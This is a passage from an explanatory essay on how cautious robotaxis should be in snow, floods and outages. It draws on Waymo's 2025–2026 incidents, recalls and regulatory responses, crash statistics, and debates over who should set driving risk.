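The cases in between are harder to judge, such as when a car stops for a pedestrian who then stays on the kerb. Judging them would require a record of how hard the car braked, but the federal reports give only its speed just before the crash. Still, other drivers don't hit Waymo's cars from behind more often than they hit human-driven ones, so caution doesn't seem to make extra rear-end crashes unavoidable. A car that has already slowed for snow should also need to brake hard less often.

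### Is it dangerous to drive slower than the traffic?

Many drivers believe that a slow car is as dangerous as a fast one. The idea comes largely from *Accidents on Main Rural Highways Related to Speed, Driver, and Vehicle*, a 1964 study by the US government researcher David Solomon. He compared the speeds of about 10,000 drivers in crashes with the speeds of ordinary traffic on 600 miles of rural highway. Drivers going slightly faster than average had the fewest crashes per mile, and the rate rose steeply at speeds above and below that, forming a U-shaped graph now called *Solomon's curve*.

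The slow side of the curve has not held up well. Solomon measured the speeds of ordinary traffic, but for the crashed cars he relied on estimates in accident reports. White and Nelson pointed out in 1970 that errors in those estimates can produce a U-shaped curve by themselves. Suppose 1% of traffic drives very slowly, and the reports wrongly put 5% of crashed cars in that group. Slow drivers will then appear to crash five times as often as average, even if none of them crashed.

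Many of the slow cars were also slowing to turn or had just pulled out of a side road, manoeuvres that are risky for reasons other than low speed. West and Dunn (1971) used speed sensors on an Indiana highway, and when they left out turning vehicles, much of the extra risk at low speeds disappeared. Later Australian studies by Craig Kloeden and colleagues, which reconstructed the speeds of crashed cars, found no rise in risk below the average speed.

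A difference in speed still has a drawback, because it leads to more overtaking. If 600 cars an hour pass along a road at 100 km/h, 120 of them will catch up each hour with a car doing 80 km/h in the same direction. On a two-lane road, each of those drivers has to wait behind it or pull into the oncoming lane.

Closing speed matters too. A driver doing 100 km/h on packed snow who comes up behind a car doing 60 needs to start reacting at least 42 metres away to avoid hitting it, assuming a one-second reaction and braking at 2 metres per second squared. In thick fog, that may be impossible. The faster driver is going much too fast for those conditions and would have even less chance of avoiding a stopped car, but the people in the slower car are still in danger. Good rear lights, slowing down early and gradually, and leaving the road if there is a safe place to do so all reduce that danger.

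### Long gaps and full roads

Longer gaps between cars reduce the number a lane can carry. A car 5 metres long moving at 50 km/h takes 0.36 seconds to pass a point. If drivers leave a gap of 1.5 seconds, a lane can carry about 1,940 cars an hour. With a gap of 3 seconds, it can carry about 1,070, which is 45% fewer.

The loss is much smaller when only a few cars are cautious. If one car in ten keeps a 3-second headway and the rest keep 1.5, the lane carries about 1,790 vehicles an hour, 7% fewer than with no cautious cars. Lower speed also reduces the flow only slightly. If every car keeps a 3-second headway, slowing from 50 to 35 km/h cuts it from 1,070 vehicles an hour to about 1,020, although each trip takes longer.

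Steven Shladover, Dongyan Su and Xiao-Yun Lu (2012) simulated a freeway lane using the gaps, from 1.1 to 2.2 seconds, that drivers had chosen for their adaptive cruise control in a field test. Capacity stayed at roughly 2,000 vehicles an hour no matter how many cars used it. When every car also exchanged data with the car ahead by radio, and could safely follow more closely, capacity nearly doubled. Automation therefore doesn't have to clog a road, but a fleet that keeps 3-second gaps probably would at rush hour.

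In a snowstorm, a cautious self-driving car compares better with human drivers on road capacity, because they also leave more room. The US highway agency estimates that heavy snow cuts freeway capacity by 12 to 27%. A crash that closes one of two lanes removes far more capacity than that, so some lost capacity is worth accepting if it prevents crashes. On a quiet road, leaving more room doesn't reduce traffic flow, because the lane has spare capacity.

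Other drivers are also more likely to cut in when a car leaves a long gap. At 50 km/h, a 3-second gap is 42 metres. A car that moves into the middle of it leaves about 18 metres, so the cautious car has to drop back another 23. This delays its passengers by 1.7 seconds, and even 30 cut-ins on one trip would add less than a minute. The greater problem is safety, because if the cautious car drops back gently, by driving 5 km/h slower than the car ahead, it spends about 17 seconds with too little room after each cut-in.

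### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that 130,000 customers lost power at one point. Traffic lights went dark at major junctions, and videos showed several Waymo robotaxis stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing. Police directed traffic, and the city advised residents to stay at home.

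Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But a car would sometimes request a "confirmation check" before going. Waymo had introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when it had far fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time so many cars requested checks at once that a backlog built up, and the company acknowledged that cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

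A queue like this can grow quickly. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company has enough staff to answer 40 requests a minute. At 30 requests a minute, hardly any car waits long. At 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 every minute, and after half an hour a new request takes 15 minutes to reach the front. Each car's request is reasonable, but the checks work only if the cars don't all need them at the same time. In a blackout they do, because they run the same software and respond in the same way.

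Some of the stopped robotaxis then blocked other robotaxis, according to a comment published by Stanford CIS. Clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the company's remote staff handle each car separately. A car waiting at a junction also obstructs buses and fire engines, even if its own passengers are safe.

As the outage went on, Waymo paused its service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. Afterwards it began updating the whole fleet with information about regional power cuts, so that the cars could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised to revise its emergency plans and its training for first responders. The company didn't say how many cars had stalled or for how long, so its account isn't enough to establish how much of the gridlock was its fault.

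Fewer checks presumably make each dark junction slightly riskier but make robotaxis less likely to block the city. That seems a sensible trade, but it fixes only one cause of mass stopping. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, says in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. An ice storm would be another good test, since it can bring down power lines and make roads slippery at the same time.

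Robotaxis caused trouble in San Francisco again the next summer, when Waymo's cars were involved in gridlock during the Fourth of July celebrations. Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked for statewide robotaxi standards for major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

### Ambulances and riders who go another way

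A self-driving car that stops out of caution for two minutes in a narrow street could do more harm than a minor collision if it blocks an ambulance, and that harm wouldn't appear in the company's crash figures. The American Heart Association estimates that the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest falls by 7 to 10% for every minute without CPR and defibrillation.

There is evidence that such delays happen, but not of how much harm they do. A CNN investigation summarised in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) found disrupted emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. In July 2026 a federal lawmaker proposed national standards to keep robotaxis from blocking first responders (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*). A fair assessment would also count how often human drivers block ambulances, since they too double-park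 and freeze at sirens, although a police officer can usually tell them to move.

Caution can also discourage riders. Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers on the same streets. Suppose a new setting halved Waymo's rate but made trips so slow that one rider in ten took a human-driven car instead. The average rate for all riders would be about 0.68, roughly the same as before. Neither rate is known for snow, and some people would stay at home, which is safer than travelling in either kind of car.

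Air travel offers some evidence of this effect. Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon (2007) studied the stricter baggage screening that American airports introduced after the attacks of September 2001. They estimated that it reduced passenger numbers by about 6%, and that the switch from flying to driving caused more than 100 extra road deaths in the last three months of 2002. The estimate of deaths depends on how many of those people drove instead. Similarly, a robotaxi company that suspends service whenever it snows lightly may improve its own safety record while leaving its riders to travel with more dangerous drivers.

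### More assertive cars

Waymo has been making its cars less cautious. The reporter Katherine Bindley recalled in NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) that they used to let everyone else go first at a four-way stop. By June 2025, they had begun to roll forward at a crosswalk when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) reported that Waymo had confirmed the change.

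Waymo wants its cars to be "confidently assertive". In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), product manager Chris Ludwick says that passive cars disrupt traffic and that making them more assertive was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco. He gives the example of a delivery truck stopped in the lane. The law requires drivers both to stay behind a double yellow line and not to obstruct traffic, and most people would cross the line to get round the truck. Waymo's cars now do too. One regular passenger, who had once sat behind a double-parked car for several minutes, said she was now happy to ride downtown.

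Other residents were less pleased. A man was startled when a Waymo accelerated as soon as he had walked past its front. Police in San Bruno stopped another Waymo after an illegal U-turn. Waymo says it designs its cars to follow the rules of the road, so the U-turn was probably a mistake rather than a policy. But a pedestrian can't easily tell whether a car is behaving as designed or malfunctioning.

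Waymo's crash record doesn't suggest that assertiveness has made the cars much more dangerous. When Bindley's article appeared in December 2025, the company reported 100 million driverless miles and 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. By June 2026 the figures were 271 million miles and 95%. Over half of those miles came after the article, but serious crashes are so rare that a moderate increase could go unnoticed, and other software changes may have offset one. Engineers can also make a car more willing to go first at a dry junction without making it drive faster on ice.

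Tesla lets the driver choose how cautiously the car drives. Gizmodo reported that an October 2025 update added two speed profiles, "Sloth" and "Mad Max", to the company's Full Self-Driving system. Tesla describes Mad Max as offering "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than its Hurry profile, according to Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*. A choice of profiles is appealing because people differ in how much they mind being late, and a driver who finds the system too slow may switch it off.

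Critics reported that cars using the system drove at least 15 mph over the limit and failed to stop at stop signs. Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation* argued that the software must be choosing to break the law, because the cameras can read these signs. The software could also have misread a sign or failed to act on it. NHTSA asked Tesla for information about the mode. It was already investigating 2.9 million Teslas over 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. The agency told reporters that the person at the wheel "is fully responsible for driving the vehicle", according to Claims Journal (2025). A driverless taxi has no such person, so this rule doesn't settle who is responsible if passengers can select Mad Max.

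### Four ways to set the level of caution

The simplest method is to let each company set its own target. Companies know their systems best, and a terrible crash can ruin them. Cruise lost its California permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work a little over a year later. But a company loses little when its car delays a bus, and it earns more from quick trips than slow ones. Its target may also be an average over all driving, which a fleet can meet while driving too fast on the few snowy days.

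In June 2026 a UN forum adopted rules that compare the machine with a "competent and careful" human driver, as Britain also proposes to do. The system must also create no unreasonable risk for its occupants or anyone else (Gardner, 2026, *UN automated driving regulation*). Sidley noted that the draft set no numerical performance limits. Instead, a manufacturer has to submit a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable.

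Part of this package was not yet in force in early December 2026. The forum produced a global technical regulation, which countries can choose to write into their own law, and Regulation No. 185, which is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. Governments have six months from 30 July to object to Regulation No. 185 (United Nations, 2026). It takes effect after that unless more than a fifth of them object, so the earliest date is the end of January 2027. UN News had expected the process to take about a month. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the global text into its own regulations.

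The phrase "competent and careful" is open to interpretation. Under proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers explain how they have applied it, and may use a model of a reference driver, a description of good behaviour, or both. The guidance does not favour any of these approaches. Two companies could therefore choose different speeds for the same snowy road and both satisfy the rule, if each had a good argument.

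An older UN rule, *Regulation No. 157*, sets a more exact standard. Adopted in 2021, it covers cars that drive themselves on motorways but need a person to take over when prompted. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* describes the two driver models that the regulation uses to decide which emergencies a car should be able to avoid. One brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. No car can brake that hard on packed snow with a friction coefficient of 0.2, so the numbers would need to change for winter. Someone would also have to decide how fast the modelled driver was going when the emergency began.

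The new rules also limit how cautious a car can be, because it must not disrupt traffic unreasonably. In April 2026 Britain proposed a clarification, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). Under the proposal, a car can join from a slip road, slow for traffic lights or wait to turn without breaking this rule, even though others have to adjust their speed. Slowing for snow should therefore be allowed too, but stopping in the road because a traffic light is out, with a queue of cars behind, might break the rule.

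A third method limits the risk that anyone may impose on someone else. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplaces, has long treated a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year as the most that an industry should impose on a member of the public, and 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, a company has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. About 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024, or roughly one in 8,600 people. Many of them were driving by choice, so the comparison with an industrial plant isn't exact, but it suggests how much more risk people tolerate from cars.

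Such a limit protects individuals in a way an average doesn't, because a fleet could have an excellent overall crash rate while concentrating its risk on the people who live along one busy street. Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp (2023) built this idea into a planner that estimates the risk each possible path creates for each road user and includes a maximum acceptable risk among its rules. But the estimates have to be right, and on ice the planner may find no path within the limit.

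The last method is to let passengers choose, which works well for comfort and for delays that affect only them. It works badly for speed in snow, because going faster to save a passenger ten minutes also endangers other people.

### Who should set risks that fall on other people?

Defenders of passenger choice point out that drivers already make these decisions. Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor (2017) proposed an "ethical knob" that would let passengers set how much weight the car gives to their own lives compared with other people's. They argued that this would leave the moral choice, and perhaps the legal responsibility, with the car's user. The law could still forbid some settings.

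Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller (2016) argued that everyone would be safer under a single mandatory setting for all self-driving cars. If passengers can choose, each has a reason to pick the selfish setting whatever others do, which puts them all in more danger from one another's cars. Surveys by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan (2016) support this argument. Most people approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save a larger number of pedestrians, but preferred to ride in one that protected its passengers. The surveys used rare dilemmas in which someone had to die. The problem seems more serious with speed, since a passenger in a hurry would have to choose between saving time and protecting others on every trip.

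Companies have a better claim to decide than passengers, because they can see the results of millions of trips and correct a bad setting overnight. But a pedestrian who never uses a robotaxi has no contract with the company and may never learn what safety margin it chose. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that imposing a risk on someone is acceptable only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. A robotaxi could pass this test if it replaces more dangerous drivers on the pedestrian's street. It would be harder to justify if it saved its passengers time by putting pedestrians at greater risk.

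Regulators can speak for those people, although they often act only after something has gone wrong. In November 2026 California ordered Waymo off its freeways, citing an "imminent hazard". According to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026), Waymo linked the stoppage to recent encounters with construction zones. In another incident, one of its cars tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that Waymo then suspended freeway driving nationwide and recalled its robotaxis to update the software. The state could see that these cars had behaved dangerously. It is much harder to decide in advance how many seconds of headway a car should keep on slush.

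The strongest case for regulation is therefore for setting a minimum safety standard that protects other people, without dictating every speed. A rule could require a car to go slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see, given the grip it can reasonably expect, and to move off the road when it can't continue. Companies could choose how to comply and could publish their results for snowy days. Passengers could ask for a slower ride than the rule requires, as long as it didn't hold up an ambulance, but not for a faster one than it allows.

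## When is slowing down the wrong response?

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed down but kept going, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood carried the car into a creek, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, and The Washington Times (2026) reported that nobody was hurt.

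Four days later Waymo decided to recall all 3,791 of its cars that could drive without a person. It described the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop for a possibly impassable lane on faster roads. The recall report doesn't explain why the software did this. Perhaps the software required stronger evidence before stopping on a fast road, where other traffic could run into the car.

### Why driving slowly into a flood doesn't help

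Most of the caution described so far means slowing down slightly when the risk rises slightly. That works on snow because each km/h of reduction shortens the stopping distance. It doesn't work in deep water because the water lifts the car.

Suppose a car weighs 2,200 kg and has an underside of 8 square metres, 15 cm above the road. Each centimetre of water above that level supports about 80 kg of the car. (These are round figures, and they ignore water leaking in.)

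| Depth of water | Weight left on the tyres |
|---|---|
| 15 cm | 2,200 kg |
| 30 cm | 1,000 kg |
| 40 cm | 200 kg |
| 43 cm | None |

As the water rises from 30 to 40 cm, the tyres lose four fifths of their remaining grip. At 40 cm, a current flowing across the road at walking pace would probably push the car sideways. The calculation doesn't include the car's own speed, so the car is just as likely to float if it drives in at 20 km/h as at 60.

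Slowing down is right for a puddle, since it prevents aquaplaning and gives the sensors more time to collect data, but it may be wrong when the software can't tell a puddle from a flood. Suppose crawling through carries a penalty of 1 for delay, turning back a penalty of 5, and losing the car a penalty of 100. (These numbers are invented.) If the water is impassable with probability p, crawling through has an expected penalty of 1 + 100p, so the best action changes abruptly from crawling through to turning back once p exceeds 4%. A planner that compares only different speeds along the same lane can't choose to turn back, however heavily it penalises risk.

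### From San Antonio to San Francisco

On the day of the flood, Waymo began using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads that might flood. It was still developing a permanent fix on 11 May, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

The temporary limits failed within weeks. On 20 May, more than 2 inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, according to AJC's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026). FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reported that an empty Waymo got stuck before the National Weather Service issued any flood alert and before Waymo's other triggers took effect.

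*Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (AJC, 2026) includes an account from Rachael Knudsen, a video journalist who was riding in another Waymo that afternoon. The car first got stuck in a flooded church car park while trying to pull over for safety, and a customer service agent had to reverse it out remotely. About 15 minutes later, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed and stopped for several minutes before getting itself out. It then got stuck under a bridge in the deeper of two lanes, while human drivers passed more easily in the other. The trip took two and a half hours instead of 20 minutes.

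Waymo suspended service in Atlanta for a week. It also stopped in Austin, Dallas and Houston, where it acted on the forecast alone, according to the Associated Press' *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas* (2026). Service took much longer to resume in San Antonio. Cars returned to the roads there without passengers in May, and the public could ride again in mid-September, according to Karlis's *Waymo resumes picking up San Antonio customers* (2026). By then Waymo had made its weather alerts respond faster to heavy rain and updated its software to detect floodwater better, according to CultureMap San Antonio (2026).

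*Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a car that stopped in front of water spouting from manholes during San Francisco's flooding on 18 November, blocking one of the few passable lanes. A passenger elsewhere in the city said his car had pulled over at least ten times in an hour and a half, and that he could no longer reach customer support. Waymo had tracked the storm and already reduced its fleet, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*, and it paused the service at about 11 a.m. The pause ahead of the Thanksgiving storms began five days later, when officials were already asking people to avoid nonessential travel, as ABC News reported.

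These cars failed for different reasons. In San Antonio, the software detected the hazard but responded badly. Judging by its speed, Knudsen's car didn't recognise the flooded road near Morehouse College as a hazard. The empty car in Atlanta reached the floodwater before any warning had come. On Oak Street, the car avoided the water but created a new problem by stopping.

### Ice that the software thinks unlikely

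Even a very risk-averse planner fails when the software doesn't recognize the hazard. In the earlier example of a queue on a possibly icy road, arriving at 50 km/h causes a crash, a loss of 100, if there is ice, while arriving at 30 km/h causes a delay, a loss of 2. Black ice looks much like water, so the software may badly underestimate the probability of ice. The table shows how this affects a planner that uses CVaR, the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes.

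| Estimated probability of ice | Expected cost at 50 km/h | CVaR at 50 km/h | Speed with the lower CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 20 | 30 km/h |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 2 | Equal |
| 0.05% | 0.05 | 1 | 50 km/h |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 km/h |

If the true probability is 1% but the software estimates 0.05%, the CVaR falls from 20 to 1 and the planner picks the higher speed. CVaR over the worst 5% can offset an estimate that is at most 20 times too low. This estimate is exactly that far off, so the planner behaves like one that uses the true probability but minimises only the average loss.

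Engineers could compute the CVaR over only the worst 1% of outcomes. At 50 km/h it would then be 5, and the planner would slow down even with the wrong estimate. But it would also slow down whenever it estimated the chance of ice at more than 0.02%, which might include many harmless winter roads. A more selective remedy is to set a minimum probability of ice whenever the air is near freezing and the road looks wet, however the camera classifies the road. Neither remedy helps with hazards that the engineers didn't think to include.

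### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo's cars showed the same weakness on freeways in 2026, outside bad weather. In April, six drove past signs closing freeway ramps in Phoenix and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the Bay Area events to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

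A car could have entered a work zone because its software gave priority to avoiding another hazard. Making the planner more risk-averse wouldn't fix that unless the planner also weighed the danger to road workers correctly. If the software didn't recognise the zone, it wouldn't have slowed down for it.

Waymo recalled 3,871 cars and gave them new software that recognises work zones better, gives the zones more priority, and slows the car when it detects that it might be inside one. Slowing down there is sensible, because a car at 30 km/h endangers workers less than one at 100. But it is only a backup, since the car shouldn't be in the closed lane at all.

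Every driverless car had the update by 29 June. At the end of July, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reported that the cars were about to return to Bay Area freeways. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported eight more incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, followed by three on 9 November. Waymo said that none led to a collision or injury.

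California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reported that the department acted because Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. Waymo must show that it has corrected the problem before the ban is lifted. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, adds that the department wants evidence that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

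Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that Waymo announced two recalls on 20 November. Each seems to cover the whole driverless fleet, which had grown to 4,488 cars. One concerned cars that didn't stay stopped for police hand signals, a fault Waymo had fixed before filing. The other concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no final fix for that problem, so it kept the cars off freeways in the meantime.

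The failure rate can't be calculated from these incidents because Waymo hasn't said how many closed lanes its cars handled correctly. But repeated failures after a fleet-wide fix are good evidence that the company hadn't fully understood the problem. An absence of injuries is less reassuring when construction workers are close to the traffic.

### When the view suddenly disappears

Sometimes the software recognises a hazard at once and chooses the right response, but has too little time to carry it out. Snow blown off a field can hide the road within a second or two. Suppose a car is doing 80 km/h on packed snow with a clear view of 200 metres. It needs about 148 metres to stop, so it can stop within its view, as the rule requires. If the view then drops to 10 metres, the safe speed falls to about 17 km/h.

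Slowing to 17 km/h takes ten seconds and about 143 metres, assuming a one-second reaction and the hardest braking the snow allows. The car's sensors had already shown that this stretch was clear, so the car will be safe if it brakes immediately and nothing has moved into its path since. But a lorry may have jackknifed inside the cloud of snow. If it comes into view 10 metres away while the car is still doing 50 km/h, the car will hit it before the brakes take effect.

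A car has to slow down before it reaches a whiteout. If it enters at 50 km/h, it needs only about 58 metres to slow to 17 km/h. Strong wind, loose snow and open fields are all reasons to slow down while the view is still good. A planner that considers only the present view will miss these signs.

On packed snow, a car can take a bend with a radius of 50 metres at 35 km/h, just within the limit of its grip. If the surface turns to ice halfway round, the tightest curve the tyres can hold at that speed has a radius of 96 metres, so the car will leave its lane even if it uses all its grip to turn. If it uses all its grip to brake instead, it will slide straight on for 48 metres before stopping. Software that detects the ice from wheel slip at that moment is too late to keep the car in its lane.

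### Stopping in a live lane

A car that has lost its view might seem safest standing still, but the driver behind has lost the view too. Suppose a lane carries 600 vehicles an hour and a robotaxi stops in it for ten minutes. If traffic keeps flowing round it, 100 vehicles will have to avoid it. In clear weather perhaps one driver in 10,000 would fail to, giving a 1% chance of a collision. If one in 100 fails in a whiteout, the chance is 63%. (Both failure rates are invented.)

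Creeping forward reduces the severity of a crash but doesn't prevent it. A vehicle coming from behind at 80 km/h hits a stationary car at 80, but hits a car doing 17 km/h at a relative speed of 63, with about 38% less energy. Leaving the lane is much better if the car can find a shoulder or side road without hitting anything else. Passengers also need to know whether to stay in the car. Two of the people who died in the Fort Worth pile-up had got out of their vehicles.

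The planner has to compare the danger of stopping where the car can stop with the danger of continuing. A car approaching a flood on a quiet street should normally stop well short of the water and turn round. On a freeway in a whiteout, it may be safer to continue slowly to the next exit. With a fixed rule to stop whenever the software is uncertain, the car would stop on the freeway too, which could be fatal.

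### One mistake in thousands of cars

Human drivers mostly make mistakes independently. If 1,000 people drive over icy bridges on each of 100 nights, and 1% of them go dangerously fast each night, they make about ten mistakes a night. Suppose 1,000 robotaxis instead share a policy that chooses the right speed on 99 nights and the wrong speed on one. They also average ten mistakes a night, but all 1,000 mistakes happen on the same night, when there won't be enough ambulances. Real fleets are less uniform than this, because the cars cross different bridges and one that slips can warn the rest.

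Waymo's school-bus recall is a clear case of a shared error. As a courtesy, the company had programmed its cars not to obstruct certain vehicles, including buses. A software release in August 2025 then changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. Neither feature was obviously reckless, but together they could make a car waiting behind a school bus with flashing lights drive on, because the software classified the car as being in the bus's way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 cars and lists 12 police citations and no collisions.

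Because its cars share software, Waymo was able to update all the affected ones between 5 and 17 November 2025, after finding the cause. Nobody could retrain 3,000 human drivers in 12 days, and the skid courses in Norway and Finland suggest that even a year of retraining might not work. But an update can spread a bad fix just as fast, and the freeway failures returned after every car had received the new software.

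Shared errors also complicate crash statistics, because the earlier estimate of how many snowy miles would be enough assumed that crashes were independent. A fleet could drive a million miles through mild snowstorms without encountering the kind of freezing rain that its software misreads. The number of different storms may therefore matter as much as the number of miles.

### Do people improvise better?

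People did better than the robotaxis in several of these incidents. Drivers in Atlanta chose the shallower lane, and remote staff had to rescue Knudsen's car twice. Most people also understand a police officer's raised hand or a line of cones, even if they haven't seen that exact arrangement before. They can watch another car cross the water, ask someone on the pavement, or reverse out of a street against the usual direction of traffic.

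Still, a person watching a flooded road mainly sees the drivers who get through. The Atlanta storm left several ordinary cars completely submerged. In San Francisco, firefighters rescued two people from cars in floodwater about 15 minutes after the robotaxi stopped on Oak Street. UPI (2026) noted that water that looks shallow can hide washed-out road or a fast current, and human drivers have no special ability to see through it.

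The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention attributes more than half of American flood drownings to people driving into hazardous water. Flash floods in San Antonio killed 13 people in June 2025, most of them after the water swept their vehicles off a road and into a creek. Forecasters have spent years telling drivers to turn around, but drivers keep going because they are nearly home, they know the road, or the car in front made it through.

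A fair comparison would need data on how often people and robotaxis met floodwater and what happened each time, which nobody has published. People are probably better at getting through confusing situations, while a machine could become better at refusing to enter deep water because it isn't in a hurry to get home. The San Antonio car didn't have that advantage because its policy allowed it to continue.

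### Refusing to drive

The simplest protection against a hazard the software can't handle is to keep the car away from it. Waymo did this for flooding by restricting when and where its cars could go. A company can start with broad restrictions and relax them as it gathers better evidence.

In the European Union, a vehicle's approval includes its operating limits, and a car that reaches one must bring itself to a minimal risk condition. No approval yet covers a winter in Bavaria, according to TNW. Waymo will need one that does for its Munich service.

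A limit like this works well when the boundary is fixed. If the rule excludes a mountain road, the car can turn off before reaching it. But a storm can move over a car that is already carrying passengers, so the company has to stop accepting trips early enough for the cars on the road to finish theirs. The car also has to detect that conditions have changed. If it classifies ice as rain, it will keep driving as if it were still within its limits.

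Even then, stopping can be risky. According to TNW, Waymo has compared its cars' behaviour in worsening weather to a motorcyclist sheltering under an overpass. Sheltering there makes sense in hail, but roads under bridges are often low and collect water, and Knudsen's car got stuck in such a spot the third time. A car looking for a place to stop in heavy rain should check its map for high ground as well as an empty parking space.

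Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told Bloomberg that pausing in May was right in the short term. In the long term, he said, "you can't have a robotaxi service that can't function in inclement weather". That is slightly too strong, because buses and airlines also stop in the worst storms. But a city that comes to rely on robotaxis will need them on many days of less severe bad weather.

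### What a pause does to the crash record

Pausing prevents crashes by the paused cars, and it also improves their average. Suppose people have 3 crashes per million miles on clear roads and 7.5 on snow, and do 5% of their driving on snow. Their overall rate is about 3.2. A robotaxi fleet that crashes exactly as often as people on clear roads, and parks whenever it snows, has a rate of 3. It looks 7% safer without being any better at driving. (These figures are invented, apart from the Norwegian estimate that snow multiplies the risk by 2.5.)

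Pausing service in bad weather has little effect on overall crash rates because most driving happens in decent weather. Pauses can't explain Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes, especially as the cities in its comparison get almost no snow. They would distort a comparison of crashes during snowstorms much more, because a parked fleet would have no crashes even if its cars were ten times as dangerous as human drivers on snow.

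Crash rates also leave out most of the failures of 2026. Nobody was in the car that the San Antonio flood carried away, and San Antonio isn't one of the five areas in Waymo's comparison. The comparison excludes freeways, and the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions. A blocked lane on Oak Street doesn't count as a crash. Companies could give a fuller picture by also publishing their miles in each kind of weather, the hours they paused, the trips they refused and the number of cars that got stuck.

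Pauses have another drawback for the company, because parked cars collect no data on the conditions they can't yet handle. Smith thinks Waymo will need to do a lot of driving in such weather, possibly with people at the wheel.
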